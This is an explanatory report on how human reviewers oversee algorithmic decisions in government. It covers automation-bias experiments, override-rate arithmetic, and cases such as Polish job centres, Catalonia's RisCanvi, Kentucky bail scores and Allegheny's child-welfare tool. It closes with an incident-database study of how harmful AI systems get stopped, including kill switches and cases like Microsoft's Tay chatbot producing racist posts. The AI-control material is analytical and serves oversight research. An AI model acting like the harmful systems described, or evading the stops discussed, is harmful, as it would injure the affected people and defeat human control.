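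Green found that several official guidance documents warn agencies to treat decisions as solely automated if the human reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. The worry is reasonable, but even a perfect reviewer at the housing agency would agree with the software 96% of the time. If managers required reviewers to override 10% of outputs to prove their independence, the reviewers would have to overturn at least 600 correct decisions every month.

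### What people do with wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, selected to resemble the cadets in age and university education. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants then usually received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their first answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was correct.

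On the easier trials, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials with correct advice, where this mistake was impossible. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimated rates are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

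The gap is large, but the groups differed in more than military education. In the practice round, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, where guessing would give about 50%. People who are close to guessing have good reason to rely on advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice trials are a crude measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets did.

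Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and they conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion seems unreliable. They counted participants as following advice only if they switched their answer, and the number of trials in the comparison is close to the number of all easy trials with AI advice. If they used all those trials, the 45% includes participants who were right the first time and received advice that agreed with them.

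Officials at a housing agency judge people, so their own preferences can influence their decisions more. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, studied this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and decided how much of a loan to repay.

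One group of professionals decided alone. A second group had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third used a "generic" AI that considered both, and it favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told this third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided without AI favoured women over men. Those who used the fair AI showed no gender gap, and those who used the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

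Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, though it might look like automation bias. Even when the AI's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The Commission's EU Policy Lab has described the result both ways. It first reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" (EU Policy Lab, 2024), and later emphasised that they were just as likely to follow a system whether or not its makers had designed it to be fair (EU Policy Lab, 2025). The two descriptions are compatible. The advice influenced each choice only slightly, but over some 5,700 choices with the generic AI, a slight influence in one direction was enough to turn an advantage for women into a disadvantage. An agency could see its reviewers often disagree with the software and wrongly conclude that the software's bias was having no effect.

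The results are harder to interpret because the researchers paid each professional according to how well one of the chosen applicants had performed. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time, so someone who rejected a discriminatory recommendation on principle could earn less. In interviews and workshops with thirteen of the participants, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Since the researchers had already told them what was wrong with the system, at least part of the failure may have been unwillingness to act.

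In three Dutch experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In the second experiment, however, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether they believed it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*.

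Their third experiment, with civil servants, again found no automation bias, but this time the stereotype effect did not appear. They ran it soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The earlier effect may also have been weaker than it looked, or limited to people who are not officials, and one failed replication isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

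The Dutch result also depends on how automation bias is defined. Comparing advice from an algorithm with advice from a human expert tests whether people defer more to machines than to people. A reviewer who accepts wrong advice equally often from either source would show no automation bias on that measure, but the housing applicant would still receive the wrong decision.

In Green and Chen's experiments, people made simulated decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. Those who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk relative to other considerations, without realising it. In other experiments that Green reviews, including two of his own with Chen, participants usually misjudged when and how to depart from an algorithm's recommendation, and some showed racial bias in how they used it. If participants were wrong in more than half of their departures, they would fail the test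 in the table's last column.

The change in emphasis is harder for an agency to notice because it can happen even when the score is correct. For example, if the housing software displays a large warning about income, a reviewer may pay less attention to an applicant's illness or debts. Counting overrides will not reveal this because the reviewer has not overridden the score.

### Why attention falls when errors are rare

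On average, one in every 25 outputs that a housing reviewer checks is wrong. The other 24 checks confirm what the software proposed, and each one delays a queue that her manager can see. After enough of these checks, it is easy and fairly rational for her to look less closely.

In a 2016 review of automation-bias research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch, but it can also reduce the number left after review. If the housing software's error rate fell from 4% to 1% and reviewers then caught 30% of the errors, 70 would remain each month instead of 160, provided the reviewers introduced no new ones. The households affected by those 70 errors would still have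 less protection from review than the agency assumed.

The form of AI advice may matter as well as its accuracy. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own experimental research on how people use AI assistance. People relied more on AI over time when its format was built for immediate efficiency, especially when it supplied a direct answer. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to spot even obvious errors. In another of his studies, human experts influenced participants' decisions more than algorithms did, but both changed how participants evaluated their own judgement.

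Spatola's article is a commentary without sample sizes or effect sizes, so an agency cannot learn from it how much difference the format makes. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests a specific change. The housing software currently proposes "refuse". It could instead show the two conflicting income figures and have the reviewer select the one that describes the applicant's regular earnings. She would have to look at the payslip to answer.

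*The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined people who used a chatbot to search for information. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Digital literacy and scepticism about the chatbot's abilities helped when it was wrong. Advice to trust the system less would therefore reduce accuracy in cases where the system is right, which at the housing agency is 96% of the time. The participants were not officials reviewing cases, so the result applies only loosely to benefits work.

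### Explanations, training and deciding first

In the experiments that Green reviews, explaining how software reached an output mostly failed to help people judge it. Green and Chen found that explanations did not improve people's use of algorithmic predictions, and a separate study by Bansal and colleagues found the same. In some studies, explanations increased trust in wrong recommendations. Lai and Tan found that explanations increased trust even when they had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see more of a model's workings were worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes.

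Explanations can still reduce over-reliance when using them takes less mental effort than doing the task unaided, and when people have a real incentive to scrutinise the output, according to an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI cited by Spatola. The back-pay fault could meet the first condition. If the software displays its reason for refusing the application, that income doubled in March, beside the payslip line marked "arrears", the reviewer can see the mistake in seconds. A list of forty weighted factors would help her less, even though it contains more information.

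Gaudeul and colleagues gave both of their AI groups an explanation with every recommendation. Participants could see on the generic AI's screen that being male raised an applicant's grade, but they followed its recommendations as readily as the fair system's. This shows that people can be shown a system's bias and still follow its recommendations. The study doesn't measure what the explanations added, because no group received recommendations without them.

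Training has a similarly mixed record. Green cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Kahn and colleagues, however, think that the cadets' education in military decision-making and AI may explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point and may have differed from the public before they enrolled.

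One of their results gives a better idea of what useful training might contain. The researchers told some participants that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested on this kind of task, and told others that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested, while the information made almost no difference to comparable members of the public. The cadets were adjusting their trust to evidence about the adviser, which is more useful than general caution. For the housing agency, telling reviewers that nobody has tested the software on back payments would probably help more than another reminder to stay vigilant.

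A short course on AI could also backfire. In the survey of 9,000 adults from which the public group came, Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they know. An agency that gives its reviewers half a day of AI training should at least test whether they catch more errors afterwards, and whether they also overturn more correct decisions.

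The remaining fix is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the software's output. She then has to examine the evidence herself, and a conflicting recommendation prompts her to look again. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to question outputs and verify them independently. Having the reviewer decide first seems to be such a design.

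Every participant in the aircraft experiment decided before seeing the advice, so the experiment cannot show how much this order helped. Even after deciding first, the public abandoned their own answers for the advice in an estimated 18% of the trials where it was wrong. Deciding first could also make people too resistant to advice, because someone who has committed to an answer may defend it. Kahn and colleagues note that they could not distinguish distrust of the adviser from confidence in a first answer.

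Deciding first also loses most of the time the agency bought the software to save. Reviewers with 2.7 minutes per file cannot decide every application from scratch, but they could do so for a sample. Spending 15 minutes on each of 300 files a month would take 75 of their 450 working hours. For each file, the agency would then have the reviewer's own answer, the software's proposal and the final decision. Once another official had established the correct outcome, the agency could see how often reviewers gave up a right answer and how often they kept a wrong one. With a 4% error rate, 300 files would contain only about twelve wrong proposals, so the agency would need several months of results to say much about automation bias.

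### What the experiments leave out

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study were paid according to how their chosen applicants had performed, earning an average of €4.40 in banking and €6.00 in human resources. The cadets received a small course bonus for completing the survey. Nobody could lose a home because of either group's decisions, and neither group could face an appeal hearing about a mistake. Higher stakes might make reviewers more careful, or more willing to accept the software's proposal because it is easier to defend if something goes wrong. Experiments with small payments cannot show which effect is stronger.

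Researchers can run experiments on real decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) sets out statistical methods for measuring how algorithmic recommendations affect human decisions, and applies them to a risk score used before criminal trials. The housing agency could run its own experiment by showing reviewers the software's proposal in some randomly chosen files, withholding it in others, and having independent officials check both sets. Unlike experiments on aircraft, this would show whether the agency's reviewers make better decisions with the software.

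These experiments also leave out workload. Kahn and colleagues put participants under time pressure within each trial, but no more cases were waiting after the tenth. Gaudeul and colleagues asked for twelve choices, while each of the three housing reviewers handles more than 3,300 files a month. A reviewer who spends an extra ten minutes on one doubtful case has ten fewer for other applicants, a trade-off these participants never faced.

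Participants also had no manager who tracked how many cases they closed or asked them to justify an override. Spatola argues that productivity targets and pressure from above can make it sensible for reviewers to defer to the AI, because questioning an output is worse for them than accepting it. If he is right, tests of people working alone will underestimate automation bias in busy offices. They might overestimate it in an agency whose managers welcome challenges to the AI's outputs.

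The biggest limitation of these experiments is probably how short they are. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 420 psychology students had an AI assistant that argued for the correct answer on either all four introductory questions or none of them. It then argued against them on a final question where they were right and, on average, 95% sure of it. This is a good way to study whether people learn from an assistant's record, but that record is only four questions long. A housing reviewer forms her opinion of the software over tens of thousands of files, usually without learning which of her decisions were wrong. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed also complained that, without feedback on the outcomes of their work, they could not judge how well they or the AI had done.

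## What records of working government systems show about overrides

Researchers have also studied how officials use working systems in job centres, prisons, courts and child-protection offices, where the queues, managers and consequences are real. But researchers often cannot tell which outputs were wrong.

### What an override rate measures

The easiest figure for an agency to produce is its *override rate*, the share of the software's outputs that reviewers do not follow. It does not show how often they were right to disagree.

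Suppose the housing agency's reviewers override 400 of 10,000 outputs, or 4%, and the software's error rate is also 4%. That override rate could result from excellent review or from reviewers picking files at random, so a manager can't conclude from the match that the reviewers are finding the errors.

| Where the 400 overrides fall | Errors corrected | New errors | Wrong decisions after review |
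|---|---|---|---|
| All on wrong outputs | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Half on wrong outputs | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| At random | 16 | 384 | 768 |

Let *E* be the number of wrong outputs, *O* the number of overrides, and *H* the number of overrides that correct an error. Reviewers leave *E* − *H* errors in place and add *O* − *H* new ones, so the number of wrong decisions after review is

*E* + *O* − 2*H*

The override rate shows how often reviewers override the software, but not how often they are right to. Correct overrides can't outnumber either the software's errors or the overrides themselves. If the software is wrong in 4% of cases and reviewers override 1%, at least 3% of cases remain wrong even if every override is right. If reviewers override more than 8% of cases, twice the error rate, they must leave more errors than they started with. An agency that knows the software's error rate can therefore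 sometimes tell from the override rate that review is failing, but it can't tell from the override rate that review is working.

An overall override rate also does not show which kinds of decisions reviewers changed. Software might propose 10,000 decisions a month, including 1,000 refusals. If reviewers override 100 of the refusals and nothing else, the overall rate is 1%, but the rate for refusals, which matters more to applicants, is 10%.

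All this assumes that each file has a right answer that a careful official could find, which isn't so for tools that predict behaviour. An estimate that a prisoner has a 30% risk of reoffending may be sound even if he doesn't reoffend. If officials keep him in prison because of the estimate, nobody finds out what he would have done. Researchers studying overrides of such tools usually have to ask whom the overrides helped or harmed and what happened afterwards.

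### Rare overrides in Poland and Catalonia

In 2014 Poland began using software to sort unemployed people. Critics had complained that job-centre staff had too much discretion, that practice varied between regions, and that staff favoured the better qualified. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person*, officials presented the software as a way to standardise assessments across the country.

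In Poland, a caseworker interviewed each unemployed person at a computer, and the system scored every entry from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. The total score placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Figures that HIIG, a Berlin internet-research institute, published in January 2018 put 2% of unemployed people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third, which reduced their chances of getting help, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

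Caseworkers could change the profile but rarely did. Trust in the software is a poor explanation for this, because in an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that the system should change. However, these are the views of offices and may not match those of each caseworker.

A better explanation may be that the government introduced the software partly to limit caseworkers' discretion. Staff who know this have a reason to leave a profile unchanged even when they doubt it. *How context matters* (2025), a mixed-methods study of the Polish system, found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how caseworkers oversaw the algorithm. Earlier research had focused on cognitive limits such as automation bias. If the Polish study is right, training people to be more alert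 would leave much of the problem unsolved.

The override rate may also miss some of the discretion caseworkers used. HIIG notes that the question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 predetermined answers. A caseworker who chose an answer with the likely profile in mind could influence the result without recording an override. If this was common, staff resisted the software more than the records show.

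Unemployed people could not appeal against their profiles, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, although AlgorithmWatch reports that many complained under administrative law. The Polish government later decided to end the scheme by December 2019.

Overrides are also rare in Catalonia, where prison officials use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. The researcher Castillo Ocaranza calls it the centrepiece of the process that leads to a parole petition, though it doesn't make decisions on its own. He found that it was about as accurate as human experts and tended to be more lenient, and that prison officials thought well of it. The officials could therefore be sensible to agree with it, which is harder to believe of staff at the Polish job centres.

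The published evidence about RisCanvi's errors is thin. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that an official 2014 study found the tool had rated 77% of people who reoffended as medium or high risk (its *sensitivity*) and 57% of people who did not reoffend as low risk (its *specificity*). AlgorithmWatch incorrectly explains the 77% as the share of prisoners rated medium or high risk who reoffended.

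The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, seems to have made a similar mistake. It says that 42.7% of prisoners rated medium or high did not reoffend, but given the 57% specificity, that figure looks like the share of non-reoffenders who were rated medium or high. It comes from a sample of only 410 prisoners whom Catalonia temporarily released in 2010.

The difference matters because the share of mistaken high ratings depends on how many people reoffend. If 20 of every 100 released prisoners reoffended (an invented figure), RisCanvi would rate about 15 of them medium or high, along with 34 of the 80 who did not reoffend. About seven in ten of those ratings would be false alarms. If half of all released prisoners reoffended, fewer than four in ten would be. Officials who almost never override a high rating would accept many more false alarms in the first case, though they couldn't know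 at the time which ratings were wrong.

RisCanvi has changed since then. The researcher Antonio Andrés Pueyo told Euronews (2024) that since 2016 it has distinguished between types of reoffending, which he believes has reduced false classifications. The audit firm Dribia, using justice-ministry data from 2015 to 2020, found no serious discriminatory bias by age, gender or nationality, but found that the tool failed to detect the likelihood of reoffending among prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison.

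The tool was still in use in February 2025, when Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reported that the Catalan government planned to update it that year. The article also reported that of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, 5,785 had no valid risk assessment at the time, because staff had never done one or because it had expired after six months. An override rate would not show these cases, because officials had no current rating to override.

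### How the Home Office makes rejecting harder than accepting

An agency's procedures can also raise or lower the override rate. The UK Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases immigration staff should act on next. A member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation.

The campaign group Privacy International obtained information about IPIC after a year of freedom-of-information requests. In *Automating the hostile environment* (October 2024), it reported that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. The group worries that staff with heavy targets and backlogs will rubber-stamp recommendations because accepting them is less work.

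The Home Office described the tool differently to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which rules on disputes over information requests. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records the Home Office's account that it set no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encouraged staff to reject any they thought inappropriate. Accepting a recommendation also did not trigger any action by itself, because staff still had to enter it in another system. The Commissioner accepted this account, but he was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold information and did not test how well staff review cases.

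Both accounts could be true, because an office can have no target for acceptances and still make each rejection slower. In its quoted statements, the Home Office doesn't say whether staff must explain a rejection, so that claim rests on Privacy International's reading of the redacted training material the Home Office released.

Even a short delay can matter. If the housing agency required a two-minute explanation for every override, a reviewer with 2.7 minutes per file would need 4.7 minutes to reject a proposal. Explaining 400 overrides would take about 13 of the team's 450 monthly hours, which the agency could easily spare. But the reviewer would face the extra two minutes each time she was deciding whether to challenge a doubtful case.

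The housing agency still has a good reason to ask for explanations of overrides, because it needs them to count overrides towards its threshold for a pause. It could reduce the imbalance by also requiring explanations for a random sample of acceptances.

Privacy International also says that staff have longer to change a decision to reject a recommendation than a decision to accept one. It sees this as further pressure to accept. That is less clear, since a cautious official might prefer to reject because that choice is easier to reverse. For the migrant, though, a mistaken acceptance may be harder to correct.

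The Home Office and Privacy International also disagree about what IPIC influences. The Home Office says the tool only sets priorities and does not recommend granting or refusing an application or bail. Privacy International says training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions, removals and the scheme under which EU citizens stay in the UK. In August 2025 it filed a data protection complaint with the ICO about IPIC and a second tool (*Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). The complaint deals more directly with how the tools operate than the earlier dispute over disclosure did.

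### Judges who often depart from the recommendation

Courts give officials much more freedom than Polish job centres did. Kentucky has scored defendants' pretrial risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. Until June 2011, judges received the predicted risk without a recommendation. After that, for defendants with low or moderate scores, they also received a recommendation not to set money bail, which a defendant must post to leave jail.

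Because the predictions stayed the same, the change made it possible to measure the effect of the recommendation alone. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which received no such recommendation, before and after the change. Decisions not to set money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%. Comparing defendants with scores just below and just above the cut-off gave a similar relative increase.

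The judges already had the scores, so information alone doesn't explain why the recommendations had an effect. Albright thinks the recommendations gave judges some protection from blame. If a released defendant is arrested again, the judge can share the blame with the legislature that designed the recommendation only if the judge followed it. The results fit this explanation, though they don't show what any judge was thinking.

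The American Constitution Society (2018) makes the same reform look much less effective. If judges had followed every recommendation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67%. The studies measure different outcomes. Albright counts decisions not to set money bail, and some defendants who benefited from those decisions might previously have paid bail and been released anyway. Albright also uses high-risk cases to estimate what would have happened without the recommendations.

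Together, the figures suggest that judges often went against the recommendations, but that the recommendations still changed many decisions. Similarly, in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals often rejected the AI's advice but still shifted in its direction.

Among defendants with identical scores, Black defendants gained less from the recommendations than white defendants did. Albright attributes this mainly to differences between judges, because those who dealt with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations. A judge in Kentucky could therefore respond to every defendant in the same way and still contribute to a wider racial gap across the state, which an agency would miss if it checked each official's overrides separately for bias. In the Dutch experiment on teachers, by contrast, participants treated predictions differently according to the ethnicity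 of the person concerned.

Albright's data end in 2013, and judges may have responded differently to risk scores since then. Kentucky was still using risk scoring, according to a 2025 account from the Minneapolis Fed.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examined a risk score that Virginia judges saw when sentencing people for felonies. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. The state had explicitly told judges that the tool was meant to reduce the prison population, according to an abstract of the study in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). Incarceration did not fall overall, and Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety.

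Stevenson and Doleac take judges' systematic departures from the recommendations as a sign that the judges had other objectives. Albright cites the study among those suggesting that decision-makers respond differently to algorithms depending on a person's age or socioeconomic status. For example, a judge might give a young defendant a shorter sentence because youth makes him less culpable, even if it raises his predicted risk. A lawmaker who cares only about reoffending would call that override a mistake, but one who cares about blame might call it correct.

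Researchers studying bail can separate poor judgement from different goals by comparing a judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If a judge releases 70%, they can estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. If the judge's group has more rearrests, her leniency can't explain the difference. The estimate is difficult because nobody observed what the people she detained would have done if released, and the comparison leaves out any goal other than preventing misconduct.

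In the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac also reported that Virginia judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In Spatola's experiments, by contrast, participants came to rely on the AI more, especially when it gave direct answers. This may be because the score is only one of many things a sentencing judge considers. The Virginia finding is several years old, so it does not show how judges there use the scores today.

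### How often a judge agrees with a score nobody has shown

High agreement with a tool can mean that reviewers defer to it or that they would have reached the same decisions without it. To tell these apart, researchers need to see what reviewers decide without the tool.

Imai and colleagues arranged this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of risk scores for people awaiting trial. The PSA uses age and eight facts about criminal history, and excludes race and gender. It has two six-point scores, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag that marks a risk of violence. A set of rules turns these into a recommendation, which the judge may accept, change or ignore.

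*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* reports that a clerk in the trial numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge saw the PSA. Prosecutors didn't know the next number, so they couldn't manipulate which number a case got. The trial assigned cases for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025).

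*Does AI help humans make better decisions* (2024) compares the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including in cases where the judge did not see them. In 54.1% of those cases, the judge released the defendant on a promise to return, as the PSA would have recommended. Someone who saw only the final decisions might have mistaken these matches for deference to the algorithm. In another 20.7%, the judge chose the same release although the PSA would have recommended cash bail. When the two disagreed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher.

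An override rate therefore needs a baseline. If reviewers agree with software in 90% of cases after seeing its proposals, and would have agreed in 88% without seeing them, the software has probably had little influence. If they would have agreed in only 60%, it has changed many decisions, for better or worse. Few agencies can tell which case applies to them, because their reviewers always see the output.

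The trial is a limited guide to other courts. Its first analysis covered only one judge. The choice between release on a promise and cash bail also doesn't determine whether a defendant goes free, because some people can pay the bail. And the PSA decided no cases alone, so researchers must estimate how full automation would have performed.

*Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomised trial in Utah to compare judges alone, judges with the PSA and the PSA alone. Its researchers could see all the information the judges had at the time, which makes it easier to account for why a judge departed from a recommendation. Estimating how the PSA would perform alone still requires assumptions.

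### Why screeners in Allegheny County caught wrong scores

The best-known case of useful overrides involves the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives call workers a risk score for each report of child abuse or neglect. For a time, a fault caused some of the data behind the scores to be miscalculated, so workers could see a different score from the one the tool should have produced. Researchers knew which scores were wrong, much as they would in an experiment.

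De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test the workers. They found that workers were very good at spotting cases whose scores were too low, and were more likely to send these for investigation than other cases with the same displayed score. Many of these investigations led to help for the family. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they investigated.

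De-Arteaga and colleagues also compared investigations before and after the county introduced the tool.

| Result of investigation | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| New case opened | 18% | 21% |
| Connected to a case already open | 19% | 23% |
| No case opened | 63% | 56% |

The investigations became better targeted, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from overrides, the tool itself or other changes. It also doesn't show which children the workers missed, because nobody visited the families in reports they screened out. Social workers at the same agency also decided whether to open a case, and some of those decisions will have been wrong.

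The workers' success in catching wrong scores is the clearest conflict with the experiments, and Green himself treats the county as an exception. The workers' conditions partly explain their success.

Unlike participants in the aircraft experiment, who had only a picture and a few seconds, the workers could see the evidence behind the score. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the study, explains that they had access to the correct child-welfare history in the county's data systems. They could also draw on their own experience and on information from outside the tool.

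The tool also left the decision about investigating to them, and a low score did not oblige them to close a report. If they chose to investigate, a social worker visited the family before deciding whether to open a case. A mistaken override could therefore lead to an unnecessary visit, which can be intrusive and traumatic, but it did not by itself open a case. In Poland, by contrast, the software's profile directly determined what help a person could apply for.

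| System | What staff knew apart from the output | What the software produced | What it left to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | The interview they had conducted | A profile that fixed the available help | Changing the profile |
| Kentucky courts | The case and the risk score | A recommendation not to set money bail | The whole bail decision |
| Allegheny County | The report and the correct family history | A risk score | Whether to investigate |

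The comparison covers only three systems, which differ in many other ways, so it can't establish which condition mattered most. Discretion lets officials correct a tool, but it also lets them apply it unevenly. Kentucky's judges had plenty of discretion, and their departures from the recommendations widened a racial gap.

The fault in Allegheny was incorrect input data, and workers could notice that a score didn't fit a family's history because the correct history was available. If the tool had used correct data but given too much weight to, say, earlier contact with public services, workers would have had no record to check the score against. De-Arteaga and colleagues' result is good evidence that officials can catch bad inputs, but weaker evidence that they can catch a badly designed model.

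*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises a 2022 study of the same tool by Cheng and colleagues, which found that decisions based on the tool's predictions alone would have been racially biased and that screeners reduced the bias by overriding the tool. This suggests that screeners could counter a systematic bias in the predictions as well as isolated faults. But a smaller racial gap does not show that each override was right, because screeners could also narrow the gap by investigating white families unnecessarily or by failing to investigate when Black children needed help. Both Allegheny studies are at least four years old, so they do not show how the county's screeners work today.

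*Better Together* (2025), another US child-protection experiment, found that giving workers access to an algorithm reduced unwarranted racial differences in investigations of children with low risk scores. Workers who saw a low score may have compared a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. In that agency, pushing workers to override the tool more often could have widened the racial gap. The researchers caution that the effect might differ with other families, or with workers who have different beliefs and training.

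## What incident records show about how harmful systems are stopped

Overriding a faulty system's decision leaves the system running. Perez studied how often anyone halts a harmful system altogether, using the AI Incident Database, the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative's public catalogue of reported AI harms. The database covers far more than government, with entries ranging from car crashes and deepfake scams to court and benefits software. Perez believes he is the first to use it to study how people stop AI systems.

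### How Perez classified the incidents

The database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that would not have happened without an AI system. Perez used a copy from May 2026, which held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He developed his categories using 80 of them, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify the other 1,400. Both models read the database's summary of each incident and the same set of up to eight reports on it.

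The models labeled each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

Where the models disagreed, he decided some cases himself and applied six written rules to others. He resolved the rest against his own thesis, for example by counting a stop if either model had found one. He fixed this procedure before applying it to the full set. However, he registered it and his hypotheses only after both models had finished and he had looked at their disagreements on 200 incidents. The registration is good evidence that he followed a set procedure, but it doesn't show that he chose the procedure without any idea of the results.

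### What stopped 241 systems

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The table shows what stopped the other 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops | Example or description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private decision | 76 | 32% | Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it produced racist posts |
| Agency or executive order | 58 | 24% | The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 |
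| Court order | 41 | 17% | An Italian court ruled that Deliveroo had to change how it ranked riders |
| Infrastructure provider | 34 | 14% | A platform or cloud company cuts the system off |
| Built-in technical cut-off | 32 | 13% | A mechanism inside the system halts it in real time |

The "kill switch" of popular imagination is the rarest of the five. In 209 of the 241 cases, an organisation decided to act.

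The 80% figure depends on what counts as a stop. Perez excludes apologies, later patches, lawsuits and withdrawals of a system once the harm is complete. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez recorded no stop in that case, but did record one when Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after a car had killed a pedestrian. It is hard to see why only one of these withdrawals counts, since both came too late for the victim and could have protected other people.

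In the clearest government example, Judge Cynthia Thomé ordered the São Paulo metro company in March 2022 to suspend its facial-recognition project, after the state public defender's office and civil-society groups had sued. Her order (Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo, 2022) lists features of the planned system, including storage of every passenger's image. Brazil had no consolidated legal framework for facial recognition, according to *Brazilian facial recognition ruling can set an important precedent for country-wide use* (Global Voices, 2022). But the same state court had already ruled in 2021 against the private operator of another metro line for using the technology without authorisation. As with the export-control order against two Anthropic models, stopping the system did not require a law written for that kind of AI.

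However, the judge did not interrupt a running system. A note in the database entry indicates that the metro company had not yet used the system on the public. The company's appeal to the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo describes an order that barred it from capturing and processing passengers' biometric data but allowed it to install the equipment. By May 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Sao Paulo to proceed with citywide facial recognition program*, one metro line had 1,400 cameras with face-biometrics technology. The order may have allowed some of these cameras. Perez's categories record whether a stop happened but not how long it lasted, so they can't show whether this one was still in effect.

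He also credits a court with stopping Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for raising welfare debts, although the government had already abandoned the method at issue. The only other government system he names as halted by a court had not started.

### Unused stops and absent stops

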